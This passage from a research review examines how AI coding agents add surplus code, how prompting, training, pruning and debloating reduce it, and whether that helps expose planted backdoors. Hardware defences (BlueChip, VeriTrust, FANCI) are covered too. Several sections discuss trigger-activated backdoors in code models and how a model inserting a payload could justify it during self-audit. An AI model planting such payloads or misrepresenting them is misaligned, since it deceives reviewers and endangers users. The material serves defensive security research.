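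The reversal happens because the stronger oracle reclassified 84% of the developers' apparently unneeded units as needed but only 35% of the agents'. Some of this gap is inevitable because the method uses the developer's patch as the reference. Any part of that patch that affects behaviour automatically agrees with the reference. An agent's unit is reclassified only if the developer happened to make the same choice, even where another choice would have been just as reasonable.

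Goel and colleagues also tried counting a unit as needed if it changed behaviour in any way. Agents again scored slightly higher than developers, at 0.978 compared with 0.970. This standard is useless for security, because a line that sends the user's data to a stranger would also count as needed. Whether agents or developers leave more surplus depends on who decides what the task required.

Untested differences in behaviour can also cause trouble later. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the bodies of functions from real projects and had agents rewrite them. They kept only versions that passed the same tests as the human originals. An agent then attempted a further task on both versions. It solved fewer tasks on the agent-written code in 12 of 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Where the outcomes differed, changes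 in input validation and error handling predicted failure on the agent's version better than most standard measures of size and complexity. These changes resemble the defensive additions that Zhu and colleagues found, though the study doesn't show that they were surplus.

### Why size and necessity give different pictures

Size measures compare a patch with a reference and count everything beyond the reference as excess. This works well for Zhu and colleagues, who broke the functions themselves and so knew a very small repair for each. In a real project, the reference is usually the developer's patch, which was never meant to be minimal. Size measures also count useful tests as bloat and penalize longer but valid fixes.

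Measuring necessity doesn't require a reference patch, but the measure ignores length. A long rewrite in one unbroken block counts as a single needed unit, and a stray line far from the fix counts as a whole unneeded unit even though it barely changes the patch's size.

Size is also a poor clue to whether a unit belongs in the patch. Goel and colleagues tested how well size and the "unneeded" label each identified agents' code that lay outside every function the developer had changed. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the label scored 0.72 and size scored 0.48. Even so, fewer than half of the units with that label lay outside those functions, and no human reviewers have yet judged whether they would remove the labeled units.

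The studies also differed in how the models edited code. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the models returned a complete function in one reply, which makes a rewrite easy. The Copilot agents mostly replaced selected passages in existing files. This difference may partly explain why over-editing looks so much worse in single functions than in whole projects, but none of these experiments compared the two methods directly.

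Necessity is the more useful measure when searching for payloads, because it points to particular pieces of code that a reviewer can examine. A large excess edit distance shows only that something in the patch is probably surplus.

### How many false alarms to expect for each payload

The measured rates replace one of the invented numbers in the earlier example of a reviewer facing alarms. Let *f* be the number of innocent flags per patch, *p* the share of patches that carry a payload, and *c* the share of payloads that the check catches. Then

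innocent flags per payload caught = f / (p × c).

Goel and colleagues' removal test flagged 3,987 units of code in 6,728 patches, so *f* is about 0.59 flags per patch. Nobody has measured *p* for AI-generated patches. If one patch in 10,000 carries a payload and the check always catches it, reviewers face about 5,900 flags on non-malicious code for each payload.

The result changes with the model, the task and the kind of file under review. The following figures keep the assumptions of one payload in 10,000 patches and a perfect catch rate:

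| What the check flags | Innocent flags per patch | Innocent flags per payload |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded code, all 18 models | 0.59 | 5,900 |
| Unneeded code, Claude Sonnet 5 only | 0.34 | 3,400 |
| Unneeded code, Gemini 3.7 Flash only | 1.23 | 12,300 |
| Code still unneeded under the stronger oracle | 0.40 | 4,000 |
| Unneeded code and unneeded changes to tests | 2.3 | 23,000 |
| Unneeded code in the longer DeepSWE tasks | at least 3.8 | at least 38,000 |

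The stronger oracle would reduce the load by about a third, but it relies on the developer's own patch, which a project would not have if it needed the agent's. Ignoring flagged code that doesn't affect behaviour would help even less, since only 11% of the examined units were of that kind.

Several of the inputs favour the check, most of all the assumption that it catches every payload. In fact, 56% of the patches had only one unit of code, and a payload inside that unit would never raise a flag. If the check caught only half of all payloads, there would be twice as many false alarms per payload caught. The flag rate comes only from patches that solved their tasks, mostly in well-known Python projects, so it may differ for failed patches or other projects.

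The number of flags may also overstate the reviewer's work, because one patch can have several flags that a reviewer could handle together. Patches with a single unit of code are never flagged, so at most 44% of patches can be flagged, or about 4,400 per payload if one patch in 10,000 carries a payload. A higher attack rate would make a much larger difference. If one patch in 100 carried a payload, there would be only about 59 innocent flags per payload. At one in 10,000, getting down to ten innocent flags per payload would require a rate of 0.001 flags per patch, about 1/600 of the rate in these patches.

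## Experiments that make model output smaller

Reviewers would see fewer harmless additions flagged for each malicious payload if models wrote less extra content, or if a tool removed it before review. Researchers have tried both approaches. Nearly every method made patches smaller, but some broke a lot of working code.

### Asking for smaller changes

The simplest method is to ask the model to preserve the existing code. Zhu and colleagues gave the same broken functions twice to each of 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, once with a request to fix the function and once with an added instruction to keep as much of the original code as possible. With the added instruction, the average excess edit distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131. It fell for all 50 combinations, and those with the most excess editing improved most. GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting went from 0.299 to 0.159,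 while Claude Opus 4.7, whose repairs were already small, barely changed.

The clause also raised *Pass@1*, the share of tasks that a model solves on its first attempt, by 2.3 percentage points. These functions were correct except for one or two small bugs, so a model that kept more of the code probably had fewer chances to break it.

In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to make minimal changes when repairing code in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. With this request, Pass@1 fell from 69.5% to 56.0% for GPT-4 but rose from 56.7% to 68.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, both older models. Both produced more repairs as small as the known fix.

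Asking for small changes seems to barely work on whole projects. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared the successful patches of 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified with the developers' patches. On average, systems whose prompts explicitly asked for small changes altered 209% more lines than the developers, compared with 191% more for systems without that instruction.

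Zhu and colleagues changed one clause and kept everything else the same, while Luo and colleagues compared systems that also differed in their models and working methods. Luo and colleagues describe their result as an association, not a cause. Someone whose agent writes bloated patches has more reason to add an instruction against bloat, so the instruction could help and still appear mostly in bloated systems. The smallest patches, at 50% more lines than the developers', came from systems whose prompts gave only implicit guidance about size. This supports that explanation, since there is no obvious reason a hint would work better than an explicit request.

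The measurements differ too. Luo and colleagues count every changed line, including new tests and scripts that reproduce the bug. One system left such extras in 320 of its 341 successful patches. A model can preserve the existing code as requested and still add new files.

Repairing a single function may really differ from editing a project, because a model repairs the function in one reply, whereas an agent edits the project, runs tests and edits again. Systems that revised their patches in this way altered 406% more lines than the developers, compared with 96% more for systems that didn't. A clause in the opening prompt may have little influence by the tenth round. Running one agent on the same projects with and without the clause would test this. Goel and colleagues planned an experiment with preservation prompts but did not run it.

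### Training models to edit less

A prompt has to be repeated with every request, so Zhu and colleagues also tried training a model to make small fixes. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 4,141 broken functions and tested it on the kinds of bug it had seen in training and on 20 kinds it had not. One method was *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate example answers, here the known smallest fixes. Another was *reinforcement learning*, in which the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. They also tried two intermediate methods that used the model's own repairs as examples.

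| Training method | Pass@1, familiar bugs | Pass@1, new kinds of bug | Excess distance, new kinds of bug | General coding test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the known smallest fixes | 0.932 | 0.458 | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Imitate the model's own smallest working repairs | 0.782 | 0.780 | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Prefer the model's smallest working repair to its largest | 0.752 | 0.787 | 0.092 | 28.0% |
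| Reinforcement learning | 0.802 | 0.782 | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The model trained by plain imitation overfitted. It became very good at reversing the kinds of damage it had seen but solved fewer than half of the tasks with new kinds. Its excess distance looks excellent only because the average excludes failed repairs. It also lost general ability, scoring below the untrained model's 32.6% on the coding test in the last column. Reinforcement learning avoided both the overfitting and the loss of general ability.

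The reward, described earlier, was 0.1 minus the excess edit distance for a working repair and −0.2 for a failed one. When the researchers rewarded only passing the tests, the model had a Pass@1 of 0.735 and an excess edit distance of 0.189 on new kinds of bug. With the full reward, the excess fell by about three quarters and Pass@1 rose to 0.782.

The trained 4B model also made smaller edits when repairing real bugs in another language, Java. It changed 35 tokens per working repair, compared with 52 for the untrained model. But the trained model repaired only 7.0% of the Java bugs and the untrained model 7.4%, so the comparison is based on few repairs.

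Imitation worked better in *PAFT* (2026), where fine-tuning that explicitly teaches a model which tokens to preserve gave a higher Pass@1 than standard fine-tuning in all six combinations of model and benchmark, and reduced edit distance by up to 32.6%. The overfitting may therefore be due as much to the artificial bugs in Zhu and colleagues' training set as to imitation itself.

Their reward also has a practical drawback, which is that somebody must know the smallest fix. Ke and colleagues designed a reward that needs only the broken program and its tests. The model makes a group of attempts at each program. The edit cost *c* of an attempt is the number of lines it inserts, deletes or replaces, divided by the length of the broken program. An attempt that fails the tests scores 0. One that passes scores

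R = 1 − β × σ((c − m) / s),

where *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the edit cost among the working attempts in the group. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so β is the largest possible deduction. The deduction applies only if enough of the group passed, so that a model which still struggles with a task can concentrate on solving it.

In Ke and colleagues' best setting for Python, β was 0.05 and the deduction applied once 80% of a group passed. A working repair then always scores above 0.95, however long it is, whereas under Zhu and colleagues' reward a very long working repair can score below a failed one. Ke and colleagues' reward seems safer where a long repair may be unavoidable, but the two teams used different models and tasks, so their results don't show which reward is better.

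Ke and colleagues measured the share of attempts that passed the tests with an edit cost no higher than that of the known fix. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training raised this share from 61% to 82% in Python and from 37% to 68% in Verilog. Raising β to 0.25 led to fewer working repairs in Python and fewer small ones. The group threshold mattered much less, since applying the deduction to every working attempt gave almost the same figures.

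Rewarding correctness alone had the opposite effect. Pass@1 rose in both languages, but the share of small working repairs fell to 47% in Python and 8% in Verilog. Ke and colleagues note that most existing training methods for code repair reward only correctness, so training may be partly responsible for over-editing.

A penalty in training can change only behaviour that occurs in training. Suppose an attacker has taught a model to add a payload whenever a request contains a certain phrase. If the training tasks never contain that phrase, the model never writes the payload during training and is never penalised for it. The penalty would shorten its ordinary patches, which might make the payload easier to see, but the backdoor could remain unchanged.

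### Cleaning up a finished patch

The remaining methods change the model's patch rather than the model itself. The simplest is to stop the agent as soon as its own tests pass. Goel and colleagues tried this on 3,031 patches that agents had kept editing after their tests passed. It removed only 2% of the code units, because the agents had already written nearly all the surplus code by then.

Goel and colleagues also measured the *self-audit* mentioned earlier, in which a model (here sometimes one closely related to the model that wrote the patch) drops every block it can't justify. The alternative, *test-based pruning*, runs the removal test on each unit in turn and leaves out those that look unneeded. The benchmark's tests would not exist in real use, so pruning relied on the tests the agent had run and, in one version, also on the project's existing tests. They graded the results with the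 stronger oracle described earlier, which takes the developer's patch into account.

| | Self-audit | Pruning with the agent's tests | Pruning with the agent's and the project's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 6,345 | 2,495 | 2,495 |
| Precision: share of removed units that were unneeded | 65.7% | 39.6% | 46.3% |
| Recall: share of unneeded units removed | 35.5% | 66.5% | 67.3% |
| Patches that still solve the task | 98.2% | 86.6% | 89.1% |

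Pruning with both sets of tests found nearly twice the share of the surplus that the self-audit found. But more than half of what pruning deleted was needed, and about one patch in nine stopped solving its task. The self-audit did little damage but missed most of the surplus. The columns aren't directly comparable, because pruning requires a test command that passes reliably, and only 37% of the patches came with one.

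In self-audits, models dropped 40.5% of the unneeded units that added behaviour absent from the developer's patch, but only 14.7% of those that matched the developer's behaviour. So a model can, to some extent, recognise unrequested behaviour in its own code. These additions weren't malicious, though, so the model had no reason to defend them. A model that added a payload on purpose could presumably invent a justification for it. Pruning does not depend on the model's honesty in this way, unless the model also wrote the tests.

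A second model can also shorten a patch by rewriting it instead of deleting blocks. Luo and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to shorten the patches of four repair systems. Patches from SWE-agent, the most bloated system, went from changing 691% more lines than the developers' patches to 42% more. But the four systems had each solved between 254 and 359 tasks, and each lost between 29 and 44 of them after the rewriting.

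Luo and colleagues then trained a smaller model for this job. When it was trained only to imitate concise patches, it cut too much, and the systems solved an average of 276 tasks each, compared with 293 when the same model was used without training. A further stage trained it to prefer the developers' patches to its own, which raised the average to 332, slightly above the 325 that the systems had originally solved. The average patch went from changing 242% more lines than the developers' patch to changing 4% more.

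That is the best combination of size and correctness in any of these experiments, but the averages don't show how many individual results changed. Across the four systems, rewriting broke 93 of the 1,300 working patches and repaired 121 that had been failing. In a safer mode, the tool runs the benchmark's tests and restores the original patch if the shorter one fails, so it cannot lose a solved task. Real projects seldom have a test for a bug that nobody has fixed yet, so they would have to rely on weaker tests.

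Rewriting also raises a security problem that deletion does not, because it can add code that the first model never wrote. For example, the trained model sometimes replaced several similar blocks with a new loop. Anyone worried about payloads would have to trust the rewriting model too, or review its output as carefully as the first model's.

### Leftovers from the agent's search

A group at Columbia University and Google tried to make deletion cheaper by using the record of how the agent arrived at its patch. Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026), in *TRIM*, observed that an agent often makes several attempts before its tests pass and keeps edits from the failed attempts. Their method groups the edits made between one test run and the next, then searches from large pieces to small:

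1. Remove a whole group of edits and run the tests. If they still pass, leave the group out.
2. Do the same for each file within the groups that remain.
3. Do the same for each single edit that is left.

In the main example, an agent fixed a memory leak in the Linux kernel. Its patch changed 21 lines in five places and took three rounds of editing. The first two rounds failed the tests. The method discarded everything from those two rounds, then two of the three edits from the last round. The three remaining lines were identical to the human developer's fix.

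Across four agents, the method cut surplus by 17.9% to 32.9%, and Mathai and colleagues report a negligible loss of correctness. It needed about half as many test runs as delta debugging, which has to find by trial and error which edits belong together. When the researchers instead asked agents to minimise their own patches, 3.8% to 44.9% of the results broke the original behaviour or were longer than before.

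The claim that surplus comes from the agent's search seems to contradict Goel and colleagues, who traced only 4% of unneeded code to debugging. Much of the conflict comes from how they categorize steps. They count a step as debugging if the agent was exploring, reproducing the bug or testing a hypothesis. They would probably class abandoned repair attempts, like the first two rounds in the Linux example, as steps that wrote the fix, which produced 83% of the unneeded code.

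A buildup of leftover code doesn't fully reconcile the studies. If leftovers piled up from round to round, later revisions should contain noticeably more surplus code, or agents should at least revise often. But Goel and colleagues found that 29% of the code units written during revisions were unneeded, compared with 25% of those from first attempts, and that revisions produced only a tenth of all units. They studied the Copilot agent on SWE-bench Verified, whereas Mathai and colleagues' tests included other agents and kernel crashes, so how much unneeded code a search leaves may vary by setting.

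### When the right repair is a deletion

All these methods treat a smaller change as better, which can go wrong when the right repair is to remove code. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, examined 1,703 patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. In 29% of them, the model kept code that the developer had deleted, and it added a condition to bypass that code.

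Such a patch may be a valid alternative, and a language model did the classifying. But the tests rarely check whether old code is gone. For 34 tasks whose developer patches were largely deletions, the researchers added a check that fails if the code the developer deleted is still there. Four newer models made 136 attempts at these tasks. The original tests passed 86 of them, but 29 of those still contained the deleted code.

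To study deletion by itself, Ebrahimi and colleagues built CanItDelete, a set of 200 difficult tasks from real projects where the correct edit only deletes code. The best of the twelve models, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 79% of the tasks, and the weakest solved 18%. Telling models to delete the code and not work around it changed their success rates by at most 2.5 percentage points in either direction. Giving them the exact lines to delete helped much more, but GPT-5.6 Sol still failed 19.5% of the tasks, and most of its remaining failures came from deleting too much or adding code.

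None of these experiments penalized edit size, but published rewards with such a penalty show that it could favor a small addition over a larger deletion. Suppose a function has 100 tokens and the developer's repair deletes 20 of them, a distance of 0.20. Adding a five-token guard instead gives a distance of 5/105, or about 0.05. If both versions pass the tests, Zhu and colleagues' reward gives 0.10 for the deletion and 0.25 for the guard, because the guard's distance is smaller than that of the developer's repair. Ke and colleagues' reward has the same bias. Its penalty is 0.20 for deleting eight lines from a 40-line program and 0.05 for adding a two-line guard.

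Training with such a reward would teach the model to add the guard whenever the guard is the smaller edit. Among the passing patches that kept the old code, 61% were larger than the developer's, and a size penalty would discourage those. The share varied a lot between models. For Claude Opus 4.5 only a third were larger, so a penalty could often have favoured the guard.

Leaving the old code in place can matter for security. In 40% of the guards whose structure Ebrahimi and colleagues could classify, the added condition handled the reported case and the old code still ran for every other input. If the developer's own fix deleted that code because attackers could exploit it, a patch that keeps it may leave the program open to attack. A removal test would not flag the old code, because it checks only the lines that the patch changed. Undoing the guard brings the reported bug back, so the guard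 counts as needed, and the patch can get a perfect necessity precision with the dangerous code still in the program.

A reward could avoid this bias by penalizing only added code, or by using tests that fail while the unwanted code remains. Ebrahimi and colleagues instead added 12,821 examples of deletions to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model, about 0.7% of the total. The model's success rate on CanItDelete rose from 6.5% to 13.7%, but the share of tasks in which it deleted too much also rose, from 10.6% to 16.8%. Deleting too much is more worrying than deleting too little if the extra deleted lines include a protective check.

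### Smaller patches and planted payloads

None of these experiments planted a payload, so they did not measure whether reducing surplus also reduces backdoors. The closest evidence is Goel and colleagues' experiment with small artificial bugs, in which the benchmark's tests caught 83% of the bugs in needed code but only 31% of those in unneeded code. Part of this gap follows from the definition, because code counts as unneeded when removing it doesn't change the test results. Still, the gap suggests that tests are more likely to miss faults in surplus code, which is a reason to remove it. However, an attacker, unlike a program that inserts random bugs, can choose to put a payload in code that the task needs.

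The reductions are also small compared with the roughly 600-fold cut in innocent flags estimated earlier, since removing two thirds of the surplus reduces the flags only threefold. If a tool deletes surplus automatically, nobody has to read flags, but its mistakes go directly into the program. *The Order Is the Guarantee* (2026), which tests a method for deleting unnecessary code, warns that deletions that pass the tests can still remove logging, monitoring and security checks that no test covers.

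Some recent studies do plant backdoors, but to test other defences. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) evaluates a detector that runs new versions of a program and looks for unusual requests to the operating system. *Patcher* (2026) repairs models that an attacker has trained to misbehave. In one example, such a model is asked for a function that checks a bank account. When the trigger is present, the model writes code that deletes files, followed by the correct function. A removal test should work well here, because the destructive code is separate from the code the task needs. But the defence in *Patcher* changes the model and does not shorten its output.

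A direct test would use patches with known payloads, some in separate blocks and some inside necessary lines. It would apply a preservation prompt, a self-audit and pruning to each patch. It would have to count both the payloads that remain after each method and the protective checks that each method deletes.

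## Experiments that delete whatever tests never use

Chip researchers have tested this by planting backdoors in a processor design, removing every part that its tests never needed, and checking whether the backdoors still worked. Tools for ordinary software delete code on the same principle. In the main experiments with these tools, researchers measured how often the smaller programs still worked and what happened to known security flaws, but they did not plant any payloads.

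### BlueChip

Engineers write chip designs in a language that resembles program code, and they often include ready-made blocks from other companies. A dishonest employee or supplier can therefore add a malicious circuit much like a malicious line in a program. The circuit can stay inactive until it receives one particular 128-bit value, which ordinary tests will almost never supply. Engineers can't patch a finished chip as they would a program, so the last good chance to find the circuit is before manufacture.

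Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010), in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, describe a defence called BlueChip. A malicious circuit has to avoid changing any result during testing, since engineers would otherwise notice it. BlueChip searches for circuitry with exactly this property:

1. List every pair of signals in which data flow from one signal to the other, directly or through other circuitry.
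2. Simulate the design on its *verification tests*, which engineers run anyway to confirm that a chip works. Whenever the two signals of a pair differ, cross the pair off the list, because the circuitry between them has had an effect.
3. For each pair still on the list at the end, connect the two signals directly, so that the circuitry between them no longer affects the result.
4. Add a comparison that raises an alarm whenever the bypassed circuitry would have given a different value.
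5. If an alarm occurs on the finished chip, discard the unfinished work and let software carry out the instruction.

One of the planted circuits affected the signal that records whether the running program has *supervisor* rights, meaning full control of the machine. The circuit passed this signal on unchanged until a trigger made it switch the rights on. No test contained the trigger, so the signal never changed during testing, and BlueChip replaced the circuit with a plain connection. Recording which lines of the design run during testing would not have been enough, because Hicks and colleagues show that every line of a malicious circuit can run without the harmful value ever reaching the output.

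The software in the last step follows the processor's instruction set, which specifies what each instruction must do, but gets the required result by a different method from the missing circuit. For example, it can calculate a logical "or" from two other logical operations. The whole emulator is 1,759 lines of code and took about a week to write.

Hicks and colleagues tested BlueChip on Leon3, a SPARC processor design, running Linux on a reprogrammable chip. They planted three attacks. One gave an ordinary program supervisor rights, another let it read and write any memory address, and the third was the trigger for an attack that runs hidden code inside the processor. BlueChip stopped all three. The system recovered from two, but after the memory attack it kept raising alarms and made no further progress, because the processor's recovery mechanism did not clear the malicious circuit's internal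 state.

BlueChip also bypassed legitimate circuitry that the tests had missed. Before any tests ran, the list contained about 3,040 harmless pairs. The tests supplied with the processor cut this to 102, the official SPARC tests to 86, and five extra tests by the researchers to 38. At least one pair from each attack stayed on the list throughout, as one would hope when no test contains a trigger.

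The remaining 38 false positives did little harm. All three ordinary workloads ran correctly, and emulating instructions after false alarms added an average of 0.3% to their running time. The extra hardware added about 1.4%. It took up less than 1% more of the chip on average, although one of the three designs lost 5% of its maximum clock speed.

These results assume that the tests are trustworthy. An attacker could make the malicious circuit look needed by adding a test that accepts its behaviour, just as a coding agent can make surplus code look needed by writing tests for it. Hicks and colleagues assume that only a few people on the design team are malicious, that a separate group usually runs the final tests, and that the person who approves the design is honest. They also checked their tests against the emulator, an independent reference for what each instruction should do.

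### Unused inputs and nearly unused wires

Later circuit designs escaped BlueChip's definition of an unused circuit. Researchers responded with definitions that depend less on how a circuit is built.

*VeriTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2013) looks for unused inputs instead of unused circuitry. Suppose a circuit should give 1 only when both of its data inputs are 1. A malicious version has two more inputs and behaves differently when both of these are on. If the tests never turn both on together, they haven't confirmed the correct output for that case, so VeriTrust allows any output there. The simplest circuit that matches the confirmed results then ignores the two extra inputs, and VeriTrust flags them as a possible trigger.

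Zhang and colleagues prove that this method finds every trigger input that serves only to activate added behaviour, provided that the tests are trustworthy and never activate that behaviour. The proof does not cover a malicious circuit that replaces part of the chip's normal function, as the tampered line did in the date parser. Zhang and colleagues expect ordinary testing to find such circuits, because the chip no longer does everything its specification requires. This is a reasonable expectation for a processor with an extensive test suite, but less so for a patch with only a few tests.

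VeriTrust detected all 33 malicious circuits it was tried on, which came from a public collection and earlier papers. BlueChip's definition missed four of the nine that were inserted at the level of individual logic gates. The tests took about 35% longer to run with VeriTrust. VeriTrust also flags legitimate inputs that the tests haven't exercised, and its final list was shorter than BlueChip's but of the same order of magnitude. A person has to inspect that list, because VeriTrust has no emulator to make up for mistakes.

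A tool called FANCI, short for Functional Analysis for Nearly-Unused Circuit Identification, doesn't need tests at all. It estimates how often one wire matters to another, a quantity known as the *control value*:

control value of w₁ on w₂ = (input combinations where changing w₁ changes w₂) / (all input combinations).

In a circuit that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, changing one input matters only if the other is 1, so the control value is 1/2. Backdoor triggers typically have far lower values. *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods* (Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, 2014) describes a backdoor that activates when a 40-bit counter reaches its last value. The circuit that checks the counter switches on in only one of about 1.1 trillion states, so its input wires almost never affect its output. FANCI samples the input combinations because there are too many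 to test them all, and flags wires that are nearly unused by this measure.

FANCI's developers let other research groups attack the tool in a 2013 contest. Each submitted design contained one backdoor, and the teams could choose an existing design or invent their own. The developers had about three days to run FANCI and spent roughly an hour per design examining what it flagged. They found every rarely active backdoor but only a few of the frequently active ones. One university team submitted two frequently active backdoors and one rarely active one, and FANCI caught only the rarely active one.

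Waksman and colleagues recommend using FANCI and testing together, because a backdoor that rarely acts makes a circuit look unused, while one that acts often is more likely to show up in ordinary tests. But the contest didn't measure how many of the backdoors that acted often ordinary tests would have found. Some depended on the reset or clock signal, which hurried testers may neglect.

FANCI's measure would probably work less well on software. A wire has only two values, whereas a date parser accepts any text, so almost every branch that handles an unusual date would look nearly unused. Tools that delete code from programs have mostly relied on tests or on analyzing which functions can call each other.

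### Removing features from programs

Most programs have features that a given user never needs. *Debloating* automatically removes such features, or other code and dependencies that a given use does not need, to leave attackers fewer flaws to exploit.

*Effective Program Debloating via Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presents the tool CHISEL and uses a security flaw in the archiving program tar as an example of the harm that bloat can cause. The user gives CHISEL a program's source code and a script that tests the features to keep. CHISEL deletes some code, compiles what remains, runs the script, and repeats this many times. It learns from earlier attempts which deletions are likely to fail, so it wastes less time on them. According to the project page, the result is 1-minimal at the level of single statements, and the tool avoids introducing new errors or vulnerabilities.

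Qian, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *RAZOR*, ran CHISEL's versions of ten small Unix programs on the test cases that CHISEL's developers had supplied and found many new errors. Only three of the programs passed every test. The compression program bzip2 decompressed files whatever the user asked for, gzip got stuck in an endless loop, and the search program grep found the right text but printed nothing. CHISEL had accepted these versions because the scripts it used as an oracle were too weak. They discarded everything the programs printed and counted a run that exceeded the time limit as a success.

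More careful checking would not have solved the whole problem. Qian and colleagues recorded which code ran on a set of sample inputs, deleted the rest, and ran the reduced programs on new inputs that used the same features. The reduced grep failed on all 38 new inputs, and two other programs failed on more than half of theirs. The reduced sort failed on files with empty lines because no sample had contained one.

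Their own tool, RAZOR, therefore keeps some code that never ran if it closely resembles code that did. Its strictest rule allows new jumps only between pieces of code that both ran. The more lenient rules also keep untested paths that call no functions, then paths that call only library functions the samples used, and finally paths that call similar functions. Under the most lenient rule, all ten Unix programs passed, and RAZOR still removed about two thirds of their code.

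The approach also worked fairly well on the Firefox browser. Qian and colleagues recorded Firefox loading 25 popular websites, then tested it on 25 others. With all unused code deleted, it crashed on 13 of the new sites. When RAZOR kept unused paths that called only library functions already used in the recordings, Firefox crashed on none, and RAZOR still removed 60% of the code. But the results depended on the choice of sites, and in 14 of 20 random splits of the same 50 sites, one or two test sites failed.

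RAZOR's leniency could make it worse at removing backdoors, because a rule that keeps an untested error handler may also keep an untested payload. A stricter rule that deletes the payload may delete the error handler too. Qian and colleagues planted no payloads, so their results do not show how often either would happen.

### How often debloated programs still work

In *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools*, Brown, Meily and colleagues (2023) ran ten tools on 20 programs, from a command that creates folders to the web server nginx. Overall, 42.5% of attempts produced a program that could complete a performance test, but the rate fell to 22% for the ten medium and large programs.

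A program could pass that test and still be faulty. Brown and colleagues compared 90 programs that had passed with their originals on many varied inputs and found errors or crashes in 25. Another 39 still contained features that the tool should have removed. The remaining 26, or 13% of all attempts by their count, passed both checks.

Success depended heavily on what the tools tried to delete. Half of the attempts succeeded when tools tried to remove only code that no use of the program needs, mainly library functions it can never call. Only 3.3% succeeded when tools tried to remove features that some users need and others don't, and all but one of those successes involved the simplest programs.

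A backdoor counts as a feature here because its code can run once the trigger occurs. A tool that deletes only functions that can never be called would leave it in place, so removing it would require the kind of deletion that almost always failed. The hardware experiments were easier in one respect, because the processor already had a detailed specification and verification tests, whereas Brown and colleagues had to write a list of wanted features and sample commands for each program.

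### What happened to known vulnerabilities

Deleting more code did not always leave fewer known security flaws. The ten Unix programs that Qian and colleagues examined originally contained ten known flaws. RAZOR removed four of them, leaving six. CHISEL deleted more code and removed six of the flaws, but it also brought back three others, two in bzip2 and one in grep, by deleting the developers' fixes. Its programs therefore ended up with seven.

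Some of CHISEL's deletions also removed data-size checks, which let attackers write past the end of the reserved memory. This confirms the earlier worry about protective checks that no test covers.

*Improving Program Debloating with 1-DU Chain Minimality* (2024) presents a later tool intended as a compromise between CHISEL and RAZOR. The paper's comparison likewise lists reintroduced vulnerabilities as a weakness of CHISEL but not of RAZOR. It also counts four program crashes each for CHISEL and RAZOR, so even RAZOR's more cautious deletions may be less reliable than Qian and colleagues' tests suggested.

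Brown and colleagues did not count removed vulnerabilities, because the number depends mainly on where the flaws are and which features the user wants. A known flaw usually has a patch, which is a simpler remedy than debloating. An unknown flaw disappears only if it lies in code that the tool deletes, and nobody can tell afterwards whether this happened. The objection to counting is stronger still for planted payloads, because an attacker can choose where to put them.

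### Why less code can still give an attacker enough

Many debloating studies instead count *gadgets*, short fragments of existing code that an attacker can reuse. Modern systems often prevent attackers from running code they bring in themselves, but an attacker who can redirect a running program may still be able to chain together gadgets already in it.

Qian and colleagues report that RAZOR removed 61.9% of the gadgets in the Unix programs and CHISEL removed 85.1%. An attacker needs only a usable set of gadgets, though, so if 100 fragments can all move a value into the same place, deleting 99 of them may not hinder the attack. Debloating can also create new gadgets, because changing the source code or how it is compiled produces different machine instructions.

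Brown and colleagues therefore measured what the remaining gadgets could do. They divided the operations needed for a practical attack into 11 classes and counted how many classes each program's gadgets covered. Most tools changed the average by less than two classes, which the researchers considered insignificant. The one significant increase came from TRIMMER, which raised the average for the four most complex programs by 3.5 classes.

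The results were also mixed for gadgets that ask the operating system to do something, such as start another program. CHISEL eliminated all of these from three programs but introduced them into one that had none. A company developed CHISEL further, and its version eliminated them from one program and introduced them into three.

Debloating did help against attacks written for the original program. These would not work unchanged on 109 of the 136 debloated programs, because no gadget was still at its original address. This benefit comes from rearranging the code, so developers can also get it by randomizing the layout without deleting anything.

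### Dead code and unused dependencies

Brown and colleagues note that debloating tools seldom target dead code because compilers already remove it effectively. *Linters*, which scan code for suspicious passages without running it, often report unused variables, functions and imported packages so that a programmer can delete them. These checks are useful for tidying AI-generated code, but they would not flag a backdoor that runs only when triggered, because it is not dead code.

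Some debloating tools make more code provably dead by fixing the program's settings in advance. If a user will only run a compression program to compress files, the tool writes that choice into the code as a constant. The compiler can then prove that the decompression branch never runs and delete it. Brown and colleagues point out that this doesn't suit features that depend on input arriving while the program runs, such as commands sent over a network. The compiler would have to keep a backdoor triggered by such input, because it can't rule out that the input will arrive.

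Dependencies are a larger source of unused code. Version 57 of the Chromium browser for Linux directly depends on 39 other packages, but installing it brings in 298 altogether. A program may also use only a small part of each package. One tool that Brown and colleagues tested works out which library functions a program could call and keeps only those. For the ten simplest programs, this reduced each program and its libraries to an average of 22% of their original size.

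The tool finds these functions by following the calls in the code, so its results don't depend on which features the tests use. It can make mistakes when a program chooses a function indirectly while running. The security gain may be modest, because attackers can rarely exploit a flaw in a function the program can't reach. Removing a whole unused package is more valuable if the package is malicious, since some packages run code when they are installed or loaded, before the program calls any of their functions.

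The debloating tools TRIMMER and OCCAM are meant to remove code, but they made some programs depend on large libraries that those programs had not used before. A minimality check on the finished program would have to cover what the debloating tool added as well as what the original developers wrote.

### What happens after a mistaken deletion

BlueChip also removed legitimate circuitry, but the three workloads still ran correctly because it detected when a missing circuit would have mattered, and the emulator could then do the work instead. The emulator followed the specification, which included the behaviour of any safeguard but not that of a backdoor. BlueChip therefore did not need to distinguish backdoors from rarely needed safeguards when it removed unused circuits.

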